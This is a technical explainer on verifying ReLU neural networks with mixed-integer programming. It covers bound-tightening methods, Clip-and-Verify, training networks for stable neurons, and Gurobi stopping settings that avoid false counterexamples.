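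Tjeng and colleagues describe interval arithmetic, linear programs and exact programs as versions of one calculation with two possible shortcuts. One is to cut the network at an earlier layer and treat the values there as independent. The other is to replace ReLUs with their triangle relaxations. Interval arithmetic cuts at the layer immediately before the neuron, so it has no ReLUs left to relax. The linear and exact programs both go back to the input, but the linear program relaxes every ReLU and the exact program relaxes none. Intermediate versions, such as relaxing only some of the ReLUs, also give valid bounds.

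### Spending time only where it changes the program

For an always-off neuron, the encoding is x = 0 whether u is −0.1 or −50. More accurate bounds would not improve it. Tjeng and colleagues use this in an algorithm they call progressive bounds tightening. For each neuron it runs through the available methods, from the fastest to the slowest, and does the following with each:

1. Compute an upper limit and keep it if it is the lowest so far. If the best upper limit is at most 0, stop, because the neuron is always off.
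2. Compute a lower limit and keep it if it is the highest so far. If the best lower limit is at least 0, stop, because the neuron is always on.

If none of the methods leads to an early stop for a neuron, the neuron gets a 0/1 variable, and its tightest bounds become the constants in the encoding. The experiments used interval arithmetic and linear programming.

The bias of the example neuron determines how far the algorithm goes. With bias −3, interval arithmetic gives −3 ≤ z ≤ 5, so both linear programs run. They give −3 ≤ z ≤ 1, and the neuron remains unstable. With bias −5, the linear program for the upper limit returns −1, and the algorithm stops before running the one for the lower limit. With bias +1, interval arithmetic gives 1 ≤ z ≤ 9, which already proves that the neuron is always on, so no linear program is needed. The upper limit of 9 is much too high, since z never exceeds 5,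 but the encoding x = z does not use that limit.

For max-pooling units and class scores, the algorithm likewise stops refining a value once the limits already found rule it out as the largest.

On the MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, the early stops cut the average time to compute bounds from 7.66 to 3.44 seconds per image. The resulting program was just as strong, and the solver explored 1.91 nodes on average with and without them. Tjeng and colleagues suggest adding a method that takes an intermediate amount of computation, such as the Wong–Kolter bound, between the two methods they used. This might settle more neurons before the linear programs start.

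### Tightening bounds during the search

The methods so far compute bounds for the whole box. When a verifier splits a problem into cases, each case contains fewer inputs, so the bounds on all neurons could be narrower. Bunel and colleagues found that, as the input domain shrinks, recomputing the hidden neurons' bounds each time gives clearly better bounds on y than updating only the limits on the inputs, especially in a deeper network. But a search may have millions of cases. According to *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), existing verifiers that use bound propagation therefore compute the hidden neurons' bounds once, at the start, and afterwards improve only the bound on the output.

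Clip-and-Verify updates the hidden bounds with little computation by reusing linear functions that bound propagation has already produced. For each neuron, the verifier has a linear function L of the network's inputs that never exceeds the neuron's input z. In a branch where the neuron is off, z ≤ 0, so every network input in the branch must satisfy L ≤ 0. When the verifier splits the input box instead of a neuron, it can use the linear lower bound on the output. The property is already proved wherever this bound is positive, so the search can concentrate on the inputs where it is zero or negative. Both kinds of split provide a linear inequality that rules out part of the box. If no point of the box satisfies the inequality, the verifier can discard the case.

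Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs, −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and −2 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, and two hidden neurons with the pre-activations

z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6
z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7

The property to verify is that the output, max(z₁, 0) − max(z₂, 0), is never negative. Over the whole box, z₁ lies between −2 and 22 and z₂ between −13 and 5, so both neurons are unstable. Bound propagation gives a lower bound of −19/6 on the output, which is too low to prove the property. The verifier then splits on the sign of z₁ and computes bounds for the branch z₁ ≤ 0.

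*Relaxed clipping* shrinks the box to the smallest one that contains all inputs satisfying the inequality. Here x₁ ≤ 7x₂ − 6, and x₂ is at most 1, so x₁ ≤ 1. Rearranging the inequality gives x₂ ≥ (x₁ + 6)/7, and x₁ is at least −1, so x₂ ≥ 5/7. The verifier then re-evaluates its stored linear functions over the smaller box. The upper limit on z₂ falls from 5 to about −2.7, which proves that the neuron is always off in this branch. The upper limit on z₁ falls from 22 to 2. It stays above 0, the true limit in this branch, because the new box still has a corner that violates the inequality. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this update takes about 0.3 seconds per case, while propagating all the bounds again can take 10 seconds.

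*Complete clipping* keeps the inequality itself and optimises each neuron's limit directly. To find the upper limit on z₂, choose any number λ ≥ 0. Since z₁ ≤ 0 in this branch, z₂ is at most z₂ − λz₁, which is

(5 − λ)x₁ + (7λ − 1)x₂ − 7 − 6λ

The interval formulas give the maximum of this function over the original box, and that maximum is a valid upper limit for every λ. It is 5 at λ = 0, falls to −3 at λ = 5 and then rises again. As λ grows, the maximum changes along straight lines that bend only where a coefficient changes sign, which happens at λ = 1/7 and λ = 5. The verifier only has to find the bend where the maximum stops falling. The result, z₂ ≤ −3, is the exact limit. The same calculation gives z₁ ≤ 0, so both neurons are off and the output is 0 throughout the branch. (The property is nevertheless false, since the other branch contains the input (2, 1), where the output is −1.)

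With n inputs there are at most n bends, and sorting them takes time proportional to n log n. When several splits produce several inequalities, each inequality has its own λ, and the algorithm adjusts these one at a time. The resulting bound may not be exact, but it is valid even if the algorithm stops early. Zhou and colleagues compared their GPU version with Gurobi, which they limited to ten iterations per linear program. A round took 0.0028 seconds on the GPU and 2.47 seconds with Gurobi, and the average error was below 0.001 for both. Complete clipping is still too slow to use on every neuron in a large network. The verifier therefore uses a quick score to estimate which neurons matter most for the output, applies complete clipping to those, and uses relaxed clipping for the rest.

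The next table shows the effect on three sets of competition problems, where α,β-CROWN searched by splitting the input box. The lsnc networks are controllers that must keep a physical system stable, the acasxu networks are the aircraft collision avoidance networks mentioned earlier, and the nn4sys networks replace components of computer systems. Relaxed clipping runs after each split here, so each half of the box gets its own update.

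| Problems | Cases without clipping | Cases with relaxed clipping | Cases with both kinds | Time, relaxed only | Time, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million | 98 s | 84 s |
| acasxu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million | 150 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always reduced the number of cases further, by as much as 96% in total for lsnc. However, lsnc was the only benchmark where it was faster than relaxed clipping. On nn4sys it removed few additional cases and more than doubled the running time. Clipping increased the number of properties proved by one for acasxu and did not change it for the other two benchmarks.

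Clipping mattered more on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues tried to prove the stability of neural controllers for a simulated quadrotor, with a limit of three days per problem. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN ran out of time. It solved the problem in about 58 hours with relaxed clipping and in about 22 with both kinds together. For a version with a larger region of starting states, only the combination succeeded, after 29 hours.

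Clipping brought moderate gains on image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons instead of inputs. It raised the number of properties proved from 119 to 126 on one benchmark, where at most 168 could be true, and from 135 to 140 on another, where at most 157 could be. On a small vision transformer, which also contains operations other than ReLUs, clipping raised the share of verified images from 59% to 61% and reduced the average time per verified image from 22 to 11 seconds.

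## Why do tighter bounds help the solver, and by how much?

Tighter neuron bounds can greatly reduce verification time. On one MNIST network, Tjeng and colleagues needed an average of 3.5 seconds per image with their tightest bounds and more than 75 minutes with looser ones.

Part of the saving comes from stable neurons, which need no 0/1 variable. If every neuron in a layer is stable, the layer is linear and we can merge it with the next, as Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) point out in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*. Tight bounds also help with neurons that remain unstable, because they improve the LP relaxation at every node of the search tree.

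### Four sets of constants for one neuron

To see this in the example network, change only the constants l and u for the neuron c. At the root node, where d₃ can be fractional, c can be as large as u(z − l)/(u − l), the top edge of the triangle. The constraints on a and b already keep z at or below 1. The root bound on y is therefore

2 − u(1 − l)/(u − l)

| Constants for z | l | u | d₃ at the root | Largest c | Root bound on y |
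|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large M | −1000 | 1000 | 0.5005 | 500.5 | −498.5 |
| Symmetric, M = 5 | −5 | 5 | 0.6 | 3 | −1 |
| Interval arithmetic | −3 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| LP relaxation | −3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The true minimum of y is 1 in every row. With M = 1000, the relaxation lets a neuron with input 1 output 500.5. The solver can prove that y is positive without branching only with the bounds from the LP relaxation.

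With the interval bounds, one split on d₃ completes the proof. If d₃ = 0, then c = 0 and y = 2. If d₃ = 1, then c = z, which is at most 1, so y is at least 1. The same split works for the two looser sets of constants, because l and u no longer matter once d₃ is 0 or 1. A split on d₁ or d₂ would not help, because each case still allows either s = 4 or s = −4, and z = 1 at both.

One extra split sounds cheap, but the cost multiplies when many neurons have loose constants. Suppose a network consists of twelve copies of the example, each with its own inputs, and outputs the sum of their y values. The true minimum is 12. With M = 1000, a copy whose neuron c the solver has not yet split contributes −498.5 to the bound, and the other eleven can contribute at most 2 each. The solver therefore has to split all twelve neurons in every branch, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 cases. If it always splits on one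 of these neurons, it needs 49 cases with M = 5 and 13 with interval bounds. With the relaxation bounds, the root node is enough. (Commercial solvers also tighten constants themselves before they branch, so they would do better than this on such a simple network.)

Loose bounds also affect later layers. Suppose another neuron follows c and has the pre-activation c − 2. With the interval bounds on z, interval arithmetic puts c between 0 and 5 and the new pre-activation between −2 and 3. A linear program lowers the upper limit only to 0.5, because the relaxation allows c = 2.5, so the new neuron is unstable either way. With the relaxation bounds on z, c is at most 1 and the new pre-activation is at most −1, so the neuron is always off. In a deep network, loose bounds can leave more neurons unstable at every layer.

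Large constants can also cause numerical errors, which a later section covers, but their size alone does not weaken the relaxation. Its strength depends on how far l and u lie outside the neuron's true range. If we divide a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and multiply its outgoing weights by ten, the network computes the same function, and l and u become a tenth as large. The root bound stays the same because the neuron's true range shrinks by the same factor. Plate and colleagues propose a rescaling of this kind for trained networks. Any time it saves must come from the solver's arithmetic or its choice of branches.

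### Removing one improvement at a time

Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of each improvement by removing it and leaving the others in place. They used the faster of their two identically designed MNIST networks, with ε = 0.1. In the table, build time is the time spent computing bounds, and solve time is the time Gurobi then spends on the mixed-integer program. All figures except the timeouts are averages per image.

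| Improvement removed | Build time | Solve time | Total | Nodes | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 1.91 | 0% |
| Progressive tightening | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 1.91 | 0% |
| Restricted input domain | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 650 | 0.47% |
| Asymmetric bounds | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 1,279 | 3% |

Progressive tightening, as the previous section explained, saves only build time.

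If the verifier does not restrict the input domain to a small box around each image, it computes bounds that hold for every possible image and reuses them. After an initial 3,593 seconds, this reduces the build time per image, but the solver takes about 700 times as long. It explores a median of 65 nodes per image instead of none.

The last row replaces l and u with −M and M, as in the symmetric encoding. In the example network this only lowers the root bound from −0.5 to −1, so a rise in build time from 3 seconds to more than an hour is surprising. Tjeng and colleagues do not explain it. Each linear program must have become hundreds of times slower, because the number of linear programs cannot account for the rise. Without progressive tightening, the verifier already solves at least one for each neuron after the first layer, and this takes less than 8 seconds. No neuron ever needs more than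 two.

The probable reason is that the range from −M to M always contains zero, so a verifier that uses this range for every neuron cannot recognise any neuron as stable. The linear programs for the last hidden layer then contain thousands of relaxed ReLUs instead of about a hundred. The relaxations are also looser, which increases M in the next layer. The one-off calculation for all possible images fits this explanation, because presumably few neurons are stable over such a large domain, and computing the bounds took about an hour there too.

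If so, the thousandfold slowdown comes from using symmetric constants throughout the calculation, and using them only in the final program should slow the solver much less. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) tested that more limited change in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. They computed the bounds with linear programs and the triangle relaxation, and compared the two encodings on 188 properties of the aircraft collision avoidance networks (ACAS), which have six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. The symmetric encoding performed worse than the asymmetric one. Interval bounds did much more harm, making the solver by far the slowest of all the variants even with the asymmetric encoding. Bunel and colleagues link the effect to depth, since the quality of the bounds mattered more on these networks than on the shallower ones they tested.

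### Why two networks of the same design differ

Tjeng and colleagues' two networks, which took 3.52 and 135.74 seconds per image to verify, have the same architecture and differ only in their training. The faster network was trained to minimise Wong and Kolter's proven upper bound on its worst error within the box. The slower one was trained on adversarial examples found by PGD.

| | Faster network | Slower network |
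|---|---|---|
| Always on | 1,553 | 3,383 |
| Always off | 3,130 | 875 |
| Unstable | 121 | 546 |
| Mean number of nodes | 1.91 | 750 |
| Largest number of nodes | 1,387 | 50,360 |

The faster network needed no branching for more than 95% of the images. The slower one also needed none for at least half, but its hardest 5% took 3,529 nodes or more. The difference in average time therefore comes largely from a minority of images.

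The number of unstable ReLUs predicts solve time only roughly. Two other MNIST networks each had about 300 unstable ReLUs per image. For the larger network, with 48,064 ReLUs, the solver explored an average of 8 nodes and took 46 seconds per image. For the smaller, with a single hidden layer of 500 ReLUs, it explored an average of 4,641 nodes and took 312 seconds. Part of this difference is probably due to the bounds on the class scores, which ruled out an average of 6.87 of the nine rival labels for the larger network and none for the smaller one.

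Stability also depends on ε. The faster network was trained for ε = 0.1, and its number of unstable ReLUs rises steeply once ε exceeds 0.102. Tjeng and colleagues found no such jump in the other two networks they examined this way. A network can therefore be easy to verify at the radius used in training and much harder to verify just beyond it.

### Training networks to have stable neurons

If stable neurons make verification faster, one can train a network to have more of them. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) did this in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. For each ReLU, they added a penalty to the training objective:

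−tanh(1 + l·u)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. If l and u have the same sign, their product is positive and the penalty is close to −1. If they have opposite signs and are not close to zero, the penalty approaches +1. For the example neuron c, with bounds −3 and 1, the penalty is 0.96. If the bias is changed so that the bounds are −5 and −1, the penalty is almost exactly −1. Counting the unstable neurons directly would not work, because the count changes in jumps and gives training no direction in which to improve.

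Training needs l and u at every step, and computing them with linear programs would be too slow. Xiao and colleagues therefore used interval arithmetic, including an improved version that accounts for neurons known to be always on. Interval bounds can make a stable neuron look unstable but never the reverse, so the penalty applies to every truly unstable neuron.

They combined this with simpler measures. They penalised the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them towards zero, and then set the smallest weights to exactly zero. They also replaced a ReLU with zero if it was on for fewer than 10% of the training images, and with a plain linear unit if it was off for fewer than 10%. The next table shows the results for MNIST with ε = 0.1, where each row adds one measure to those above it.

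| Training | Test accuracy | Images proved robust | Mean solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| + penalty on weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22.0 s |
| + small weights removed | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| + rarely switching ReLUs removed | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
| + stability penalty | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.5 s |

The first row covers only 100 images, with a one-hour limit for each. The others cover 10,000 images with a 120-second limit, so the first step is even larger than the percentages show. Xiao and colleagues say that removing weights helps because it makes the linear programs smaller. Smaller weights should also narrow the interval bounds.

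The stability penalty made solving 13 times faster here and 4 to 13 times faster across three values of ε. These figures exclude the build time, which was between 4 and 10 seconds for all these networks. With build time included, the penalty reduced the total time at ε = 0.1 by less than a factor of four. For networks trained with the penalty, the verifier spends most of its time computing bounds.

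A heavier penalty reduced the number of unstable ReLUs to 16% of the number without a penalty and made solving 65 times faster, but it lowered test accuracy by one percentage point. Accuracy fell much more on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. At the larger of the two radii tested there, the share of images proved robust rose from 7.09% to 20.27%, while test accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%. The share of images that withstood a PGD attack also fell, from 31.28% to 26.78%, so although the penalty made the network easier to verify, it probably did not make it more robust.

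### When do better bounds repay their cost?

*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) notes that solving two linear programs per neuron scales badly with both depth and size. In a fully connected network, doubling the width of every layer doubles the number of linear programs and roughly quadruples the number of weights in each. Even if solving time grew only in proportion to the number of weights, computing the bounds would take about eight times as long. Under the same assumption, doubling the depth would make it take about four times as long. Programs for neurons in the same layer can be solved in parallel, but this doesn't make each one faster to solve.

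A verifier that recomputes its bounds after every split spends this time at every node. On 20 of the ACAS properties, one such verifier by Bunel and colleagues took 1.69 seconds per node, while Planet, which builds its relaxation once and keeps it, took 0.0015 seconds. The slower verifier still clearly outperformed Planet on the ACAS networks overall, although both used the same kind of split and the same relaxation, and Bunel and colleagues credit the better bounds. But these networks have only 300 ReLUs, and recomputing the bounds this way soon becomes too slow in larger ones.

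*Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues, 2023) examines how accurate the bounds need to be. It compares exact bounds, LP bounds and "naive" bounds, which use a single limit for a whole layer and are cruder than interval arithmetic. The LP bounds were usually close to the exact ones and much faster to compute. The largest discrepancy was in a network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, where one LP bound was twice the exact value. The relative error grew exponentially from layer to layer.

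Badilla and colleagues then used each set of bounds to verify MNIST networks at ε = 0.18, with ten images per design and a one-hour limit that excluded the time spent on bounds. Naive bounds worked well on the shallow networks, and exact bounds gave the best results on the deepest ones. For a network with two layers of 800 neurons, LP bounds brought more problems close to a solution than exact bounds did. Truly exact bounds cannot give a weaker relaxation, so this may be chance, or some of the exact calculations may have run out of time and returned looser bounds. As a rule of thumb, they recommend LP bounds. They also suggest using naive bounds in the first layers, LP bounds in the middle and exact bounds in the deepest layers.

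Sosnin and Tsay (2024) measured both sides of the trade-off in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*. Their networks imitate a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every time step, which is often too slow for real-time use. In one problem, they looked for how far the controlled system's state can move in a given direction within four time steps. The mixed-integer program for this contains four copies of the network in sequence, so a network with six layers of ten neurons becomes a very deep one. A good controller steers the system back to its target, so the true range of states should shrink with each step. In the case they plotted, the range shrank only with exact bounds and grew exponentially with all other methods.

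The next table gives averages for 100 controllers of the six-layer design, with a one-hour limit per problem. The relaxation gap is the difference between the relaxation's optimum and the true optimum. The "stronger encoding" splits each neuron's weighted sum into four parts and gives a tighter relaxation than big-M, as a later section explains.

| Source of the bounds | Relaxation gap | Time for bounds | Solve time | Solved |
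|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2,217,424% | 0.03 s | 996 s | 76 |
| CROWN | 463,992% | 1.4 s | 933 s | 73 |
| α-CROWN | 8,302% | 65 s | 572 s | 82 |
| Linear programs | 5,016% | 9.4 s | 423 s | 86 |
| Linear programs, stronger encoding | 3,134% | 85 s | 272 s | 96 |
| Exact programs | 40% | 1,126 s | 5.7 s | 100 |

The solve times cover only the problems that every method solved, so they leave out the hardest ones. For a single direction, the linear programs with the stronger encoding have the lowest total time, about 357 seconds. Exact bounds have the highest, about 1,132 seconds, but they are the only method that solved all 100 problems.

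The bounds do not depend on the direction, so a user who asks about several directions computes them only once. On these averages, exact bounds have the lowest total time from the fourth direction onwards. Enclosing a bounded region in four dimensions, the number of state variables here, takes at least five directions. For a controller with one layer of 60 neurons, exact bounds took 431 seconds to compute and reduced the solve time only from 63 seconds, with interval arithmetic, to 8. For that controller, they would have the lowest total time only from the nineteenth direction onwards.

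Sosnin and Tsay also asked how far the network's output can differ from the original controller's, and better bounds helped less with this question. For the six-layer networks, exact bounds took only 5.5 seconds to compute, but they reduced the average solve time by just 29% compared with interval arithmetic, from 1,238 to 885 seconds. The program also has to encode the original controller, and bounds on the network don't simplify that part.

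For the one-layer networks, solve times on this question varied in ways that the width of the bounds does not explain. Linear programs and α-CROWN gave bounds of the same average width, but the solver took 1,795 seconds with the linear-program bounds and 2,729 seconds with the α-CROWN bounds. Differences of this size between two bounding methods may therefore have little to do with the methods themselves. The drop from 996 to 5.7 seconds in the table is far too large to explain this way.

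Image classifiers allow less reuse of bounds. The bounds for one image can serve all nine rival labels, but the next image has its own box and needs new bounds. Using bounds that hold for all images avoids recomputing them, but in the experiment by Tjeng and colleagues this cut build time by 2 seconds per image and added 56 seconds of solve time.

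## Why minimise the output, and when may the solver stop?

Good bounds shorten the search, but its length also depends on what the solver has to find. To decide a property, a verifier needs only the sign of the smallest y. It can add the constraint y ≤ 0 and have the solver look for any solution (the feasibility version), or omit that constraint and have the solver minimise y (the minimising version). Bunel and colleagues tried both and recommend minimising. A verifier rarely needs the exact minimum, so it can usually stop before the solver reaches it.

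### What an objective adds, and what it costs

An objective helps the solver choose which branch to explore next. Without one, the relaxation of a branch shows only whether the branch might still contain a solution. Minimising y over the relaxation also gives a lower bound on y, which the solver can use to compare branches. The branch-and-bound verifiers that Bunel and colleagues wrote themselves always continue with the branch that has the smallest lower bound, because low values of y are most likely to be there if the property is false.

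Minimising also measures the margin, and an interrupted run still gives a range for it. If time runs out when the best lower bound is −0.1 and the incumbent is 0.3, the minimum lies between those values, so any violation is at most 0.1. An interrupted feasibility run that has found no solution gives no such range.

The margin also affects how hard a property is to decide. Bunel and colleagues trained small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and checked whether the score for "odd" could exceed the score for "even" by more than a chosen amount. Changing that amount moved the margin from −10,000 to 10,000 without changing the network's hidden layers. Properties with a small margin, whether true or false, were much harder to decide than those with a large one. This is plausible for any method that needs only the margin's sign, because a loose bound is enough to prove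 a property that holds by a large margin, and a property that fails by a large margin usually has many counterexamples.

Minimising y can prune fewer branches than checking whether y ≤ 0 is feasible. If the incumbent has y = 2, a solver that minimises y keeps a branch with a lower bound of 0.5 open and may split it, although the branch cannot contain a counterexample. The feasibility version discards it at once, because no point in the branch's relaxation satisfies y ≤ 0.

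The constraint y ≤ 0 can also settle neurons before any branching. Take the example network with y = 2 − c and the interval bounds −3 ≤ z ≤ 5. The minimising version needed a split on d₃ to prove this property. In the feasibility version, simple deductions are enough:

1. Since y ≤ 0, c is at least 2. The neuron c is therefore on, so z = c and z ≥ 2.
2. Since z = a + b − 3, the sum a + b is at least 5.
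3. Neither a nor b can exceed 4, so each is at least 1.
4. Both neurons are therefore on, which requires s ≥ 1 and −s ≥ 1. No input satisfies both, so the property holds.

Solvers routinely make deductions of this type. When they minimise, they can use only the weaker fact that a better solution must have a lower output than the incumbent. If the incumbent is (0, 0), where y = 2, a better solution needs c > 0. The same steps then give only a + b > 3, which a = 4 and b = 0 satisfy, so there is no contradiction.

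### Two tests that end the search

A verifier can avoid much of the extra work by checking the incumbent and the best bound while the solver runs:

```
start minimising y

at each new incumbent x with y < 0:
    run the real network on x
    if x lies in the box and the network's y is also negative:
        stop and return "violated", with x as the counterexample

at each new best bound:
    if the best bound is above 0:
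        stop and return "holds"

if the search ends, or time runs out, before either test succeeds:
    return "unknown"
```

Bunel and colleagues describe the test on the incumbent for MIPplanet, their verifier based on mixed-integer programming. A callback, which is user code that Gurobi runs during its search, interrupts the solver as soon as it finds a negative value. They also required a valid counterexample when they scored the results. If the returned input did not violate the property, they counted the property as unsolved, even if it was false.

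The pseudocode moves this check into the search, so a false counterexample doesn't end the run. False counterexamples can arise because solvers accept small errors, which large constants magnify, as the next section explains. However, the solver still keeps the false solution as the incumbent. If that solution's value is −0.01, the solver discards every branch that cannot go below −0.01 and may lose a real counterexample with y = −0.005. The run may then end with "unknown", but it cannot produce a false proof, because the best bound does not rise above the incumbent's value.

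The test on the best bound follows from how Bunel and colleagues adapt branch and bound to verification. They start the search as if it already had an incumbent with value 0. The search discards every branch whose lower bound is above zero, and the property holds once no branches remain. An ordinary minimisation reaches the same point when its best bound rises above zero. Bunel and colleagues do not mention the best-bound test in their description of MIPplanet.

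In the small program with the variables p, q and r, the best bound after the split on q was 0.2 and the incumbent was 1. An optimiser had to split on p to close the gap, but a verifier using the test could have stopped at 0.2.

In exact arithmetic and with unlimited time, one of the tests always succeeds unless the minimum is exactly zero. In practice, the solver may also fail to determine the sign of a minimum very close to zero.

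### One false property and one true one

Changing the last line of the example network to y = 0.5 − c makes the property false. The minimum is now −0.5, at (2, 2) and (−2, −2). Suppose the solver finds the input (2, 1.8) first. At this input, s = 3.8, so z = 0.8, c = 0.8 and y = −0.3. Running the real network on it also gives a negative output, so the search ends. With the bounds from the LP relaxation, the best bound is −0.5, which leaves a gap of 0.2, but closing it could not change the verdict.

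Finding an input like (2, 1.8) can take some searching, because only inputs with |x₁ + x₂| > 3.5 are counterexamples, and they fill 1/64 of the box. The root relaxation may not lead to one. It can reach its value of −0.5 at the input (0, 0) by setting a = b = 2 and c = 1, but the real network has a = b = c = 0 there, so y is 0.5. The branch-and-bound verifiers by Bunel and colleagues look for incumbents by running the network at random inputs or at the input that the relaxation returns. Both methods take little compute, and the verifier can repeat them in every branch.

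For the true property, y = 2 − c, the bounds from the LP relaxation give a root bound of 1. This is above zero, so the search ends at the root. The solver's only incumbent may be (0, 0), with y = 2, if it hasn't found (2, 2) or (−2, −2), but the verifier has still proved that the margin is at least 1.

Results for Planet suggest that testing inputs during the search matters. Planet sets neurons on or off one after another, and returns a counterexample to a false property only once it has set them all. According to Bunel and colleagues, it solved none of the false properties of the aircraft collision avoidance networks within two hours. Their own verifiers solved all but a few of them very efficiently. However, these verifiers also recomputed the neuron bounds in every branch, so the difference is not due to early stopping alone.

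### The same tests as solver settings

Gurobi has built-in settings that can replace the callback. The values in the table are for a verifier that minimises y.

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| BestObjStop | just below 0 | stops at the first solution with y at or below this value |
| BestBdStop | just above 0 | stops when the best bound reaches this value |
| Cutoff | 0 or just above | ignores solutions with a higher y |

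Gurobi's *BestObjStop* page and *Parameter Reference* both advise users to include a small tolerance in the stopping value, because rounding could otherwise prevent the solver from stopping. For most users, this means making the condition slightly easier to meet, but a verifier should make it slightly harder. With BestBdStop at −0.00001, the solver could stop without having excluded a slightly negative y. With +0.00001, it may run longer than necessary, but the bound it reports is above zero. *Using BestBdStop on model*, an answer on Gurobi's support forum, suggests the value 0 for proving that an objective is never negative, which is correct for y ≥ 0 but does not exclude a tie.

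Both stopping settings end the run with the same status code, USER_OBJ_LIMIT. The verifier must therefore read the incumbent and the best bound to determine whether the property is violated (the incumbent met its limit) or holds (the bound met its limit). Gurobi's *Parameter Groups* warns that the solver may run well past a limit before checking it.

A callback is more flexible than BestObjStop because it can run the real network before deciding whether to stop. With BestObjStop, the verifier can check the input only after the solver has stopped. Kostja Siefen (2018) explained in *How to set lower bound in Gurobi*, a thread in the solver's user group, that a callback cannot change settings during a run. But a callback can read the incumbent's value and the best bound and end the run, which is all the two tests require.

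Gurobi's Cutoff parameter gives a minimisation the main advantage of the feasibility version. According to the *Cutoff* page, users set it to indicate that they aren't interested in solutions worse than a given value. If the optimum is worse, the run ends with the status CUTOFF, which here means that the property holds. Gurobi's sources differ on ties. According to the page, the solver returns an optimum equal to the cutoff, but Siefen (2016) wrote in an earlier user group thread that the solver ignores solutions with a "worse or equal" value. A verifier that counts ties as violations should therefore set the cutoff slightly above zero.

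The feasibility version needs a different setting. *Is there a way to stop optimization process when feasible solution is found?*, a thread on the Julia programming language forum, recommends setting the objective to zero or Gurobi's SolutionLimit to 1. Setting SolutionLimit to 1 would be a mistake in the minimising version, because the first solution can be any allowed input and usually has a positive y.

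Verifiers have used such settings. ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich, combines bound propagation with mixed-integer programs that it solves with Gurobi. The code published with *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) runs a modified ERAN in two modes. In the early-exit mode, Gurobi stops at the first point where the equivalent of y is negative and below a small threshold. In the optimal mode, it continues until it finds the minimum.

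### False counterexamples at zero

The strongest evidence for minimising comes from a test of accuracy on the CollisionDetection benchmark, which contains 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The network has six inputs and two hidden layers of 40 and 19 neurons, with max-pooling after the first. Ruediger Ehlers, who created the benchmark, searched for the largest region around each training example in which the prediction stays the same, by repeatedly halving the range of possible sizes. Some of the resulting properties are therefore only just true or only just false.

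Bunel and colleagues ran four big-M versions on these properties:

| Version | Neuron bounds | Constants | Task for the solver | All 500 solved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | interval arithmetic | l and u | find any solution with y ≤ 0 | no |
| Planet-symfeasible | LP relaxation | symmetric M | find any solution with y ≤ 0 | no |
| Planet-feasible | LP relaxation | l and u | find any solution with y ≤ 0 | no |
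| Planet-opt (MIPplanet) | LP relaxation | l and u | minimise y, stop at a negative value | yes |

The feasibility versions failed because they returned false counterexamples, not because they ran out of time. Each stopped as soon as it found a solution with the value zero, and some of these solutions were invalid because of the large constants in the encoding.

The value was zero because linear programming methods usually return a corner of the region that the constraints allow, and y ≤ 0 is often one of the constraints that meet at that corner. Nothing then requires the solver to go further below zero. At exactly zero, a tiny numerical error can determine whether the input is a counterexample or harmless. A solver that minimises y continues past zero if it can, so it tends to return inputs that violate the property more clearly.

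Planet-opt also had a stricter stopping rule than the feasibility versions, so the comparison does not show that the objective alone makes the difference. Planet-opt required a negative value, while the feasibility versions accepted zero. A feasibility version with the constraint y ≤ −0.001 would also reject solutions at zero. But if it found no solution, it would prove only that y is always above −0.001, and on a benchmark with so many close cases it could miss real counterexamples, which minimising avoids because it needs no such margin.

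The reported results for another baseline, BlackBox, are inconsistent. BlackBox passes the ReLUs directly to Gurobi, which encodes them itself. According to the 2020 paper by Bunel and colleagues, BlackBox also minimises y and stops at a negative value. The paper's appendix reports that BlackBox and Planet-opt both solved every CollisionDetection property, but according to two figure captions in the same paper, BlackBox returned incorrect counterexamples.

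An earlier version, *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (NeurIPS 2018), suggests an explanation. In that paper, Bunel and colleagues wrote that only Planet-opt solved every property and that BlackBox failed for the same reason as the feasibility versions. The captions in the two papers are almost identical. Bunel and colleagues probably changed BlackBox to minimise y for the 2020 paper and kept the old captions. If so, BlackBox is a second case in which minimising removed the errors. If the 2020 captions are right, minimising does not reliably prevent them. The result for Planet-opt is the same in both papers.

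### When the first counterexample is not enough

A user who wants to know how badly a property can fail needs the minimum of y. In the example above where the property is false, stopping at (2, 1.8) would give a violation of 0.3, although the worst is 0.5. The simplest way to find the minimum is to let the solver run until it closes the gap.

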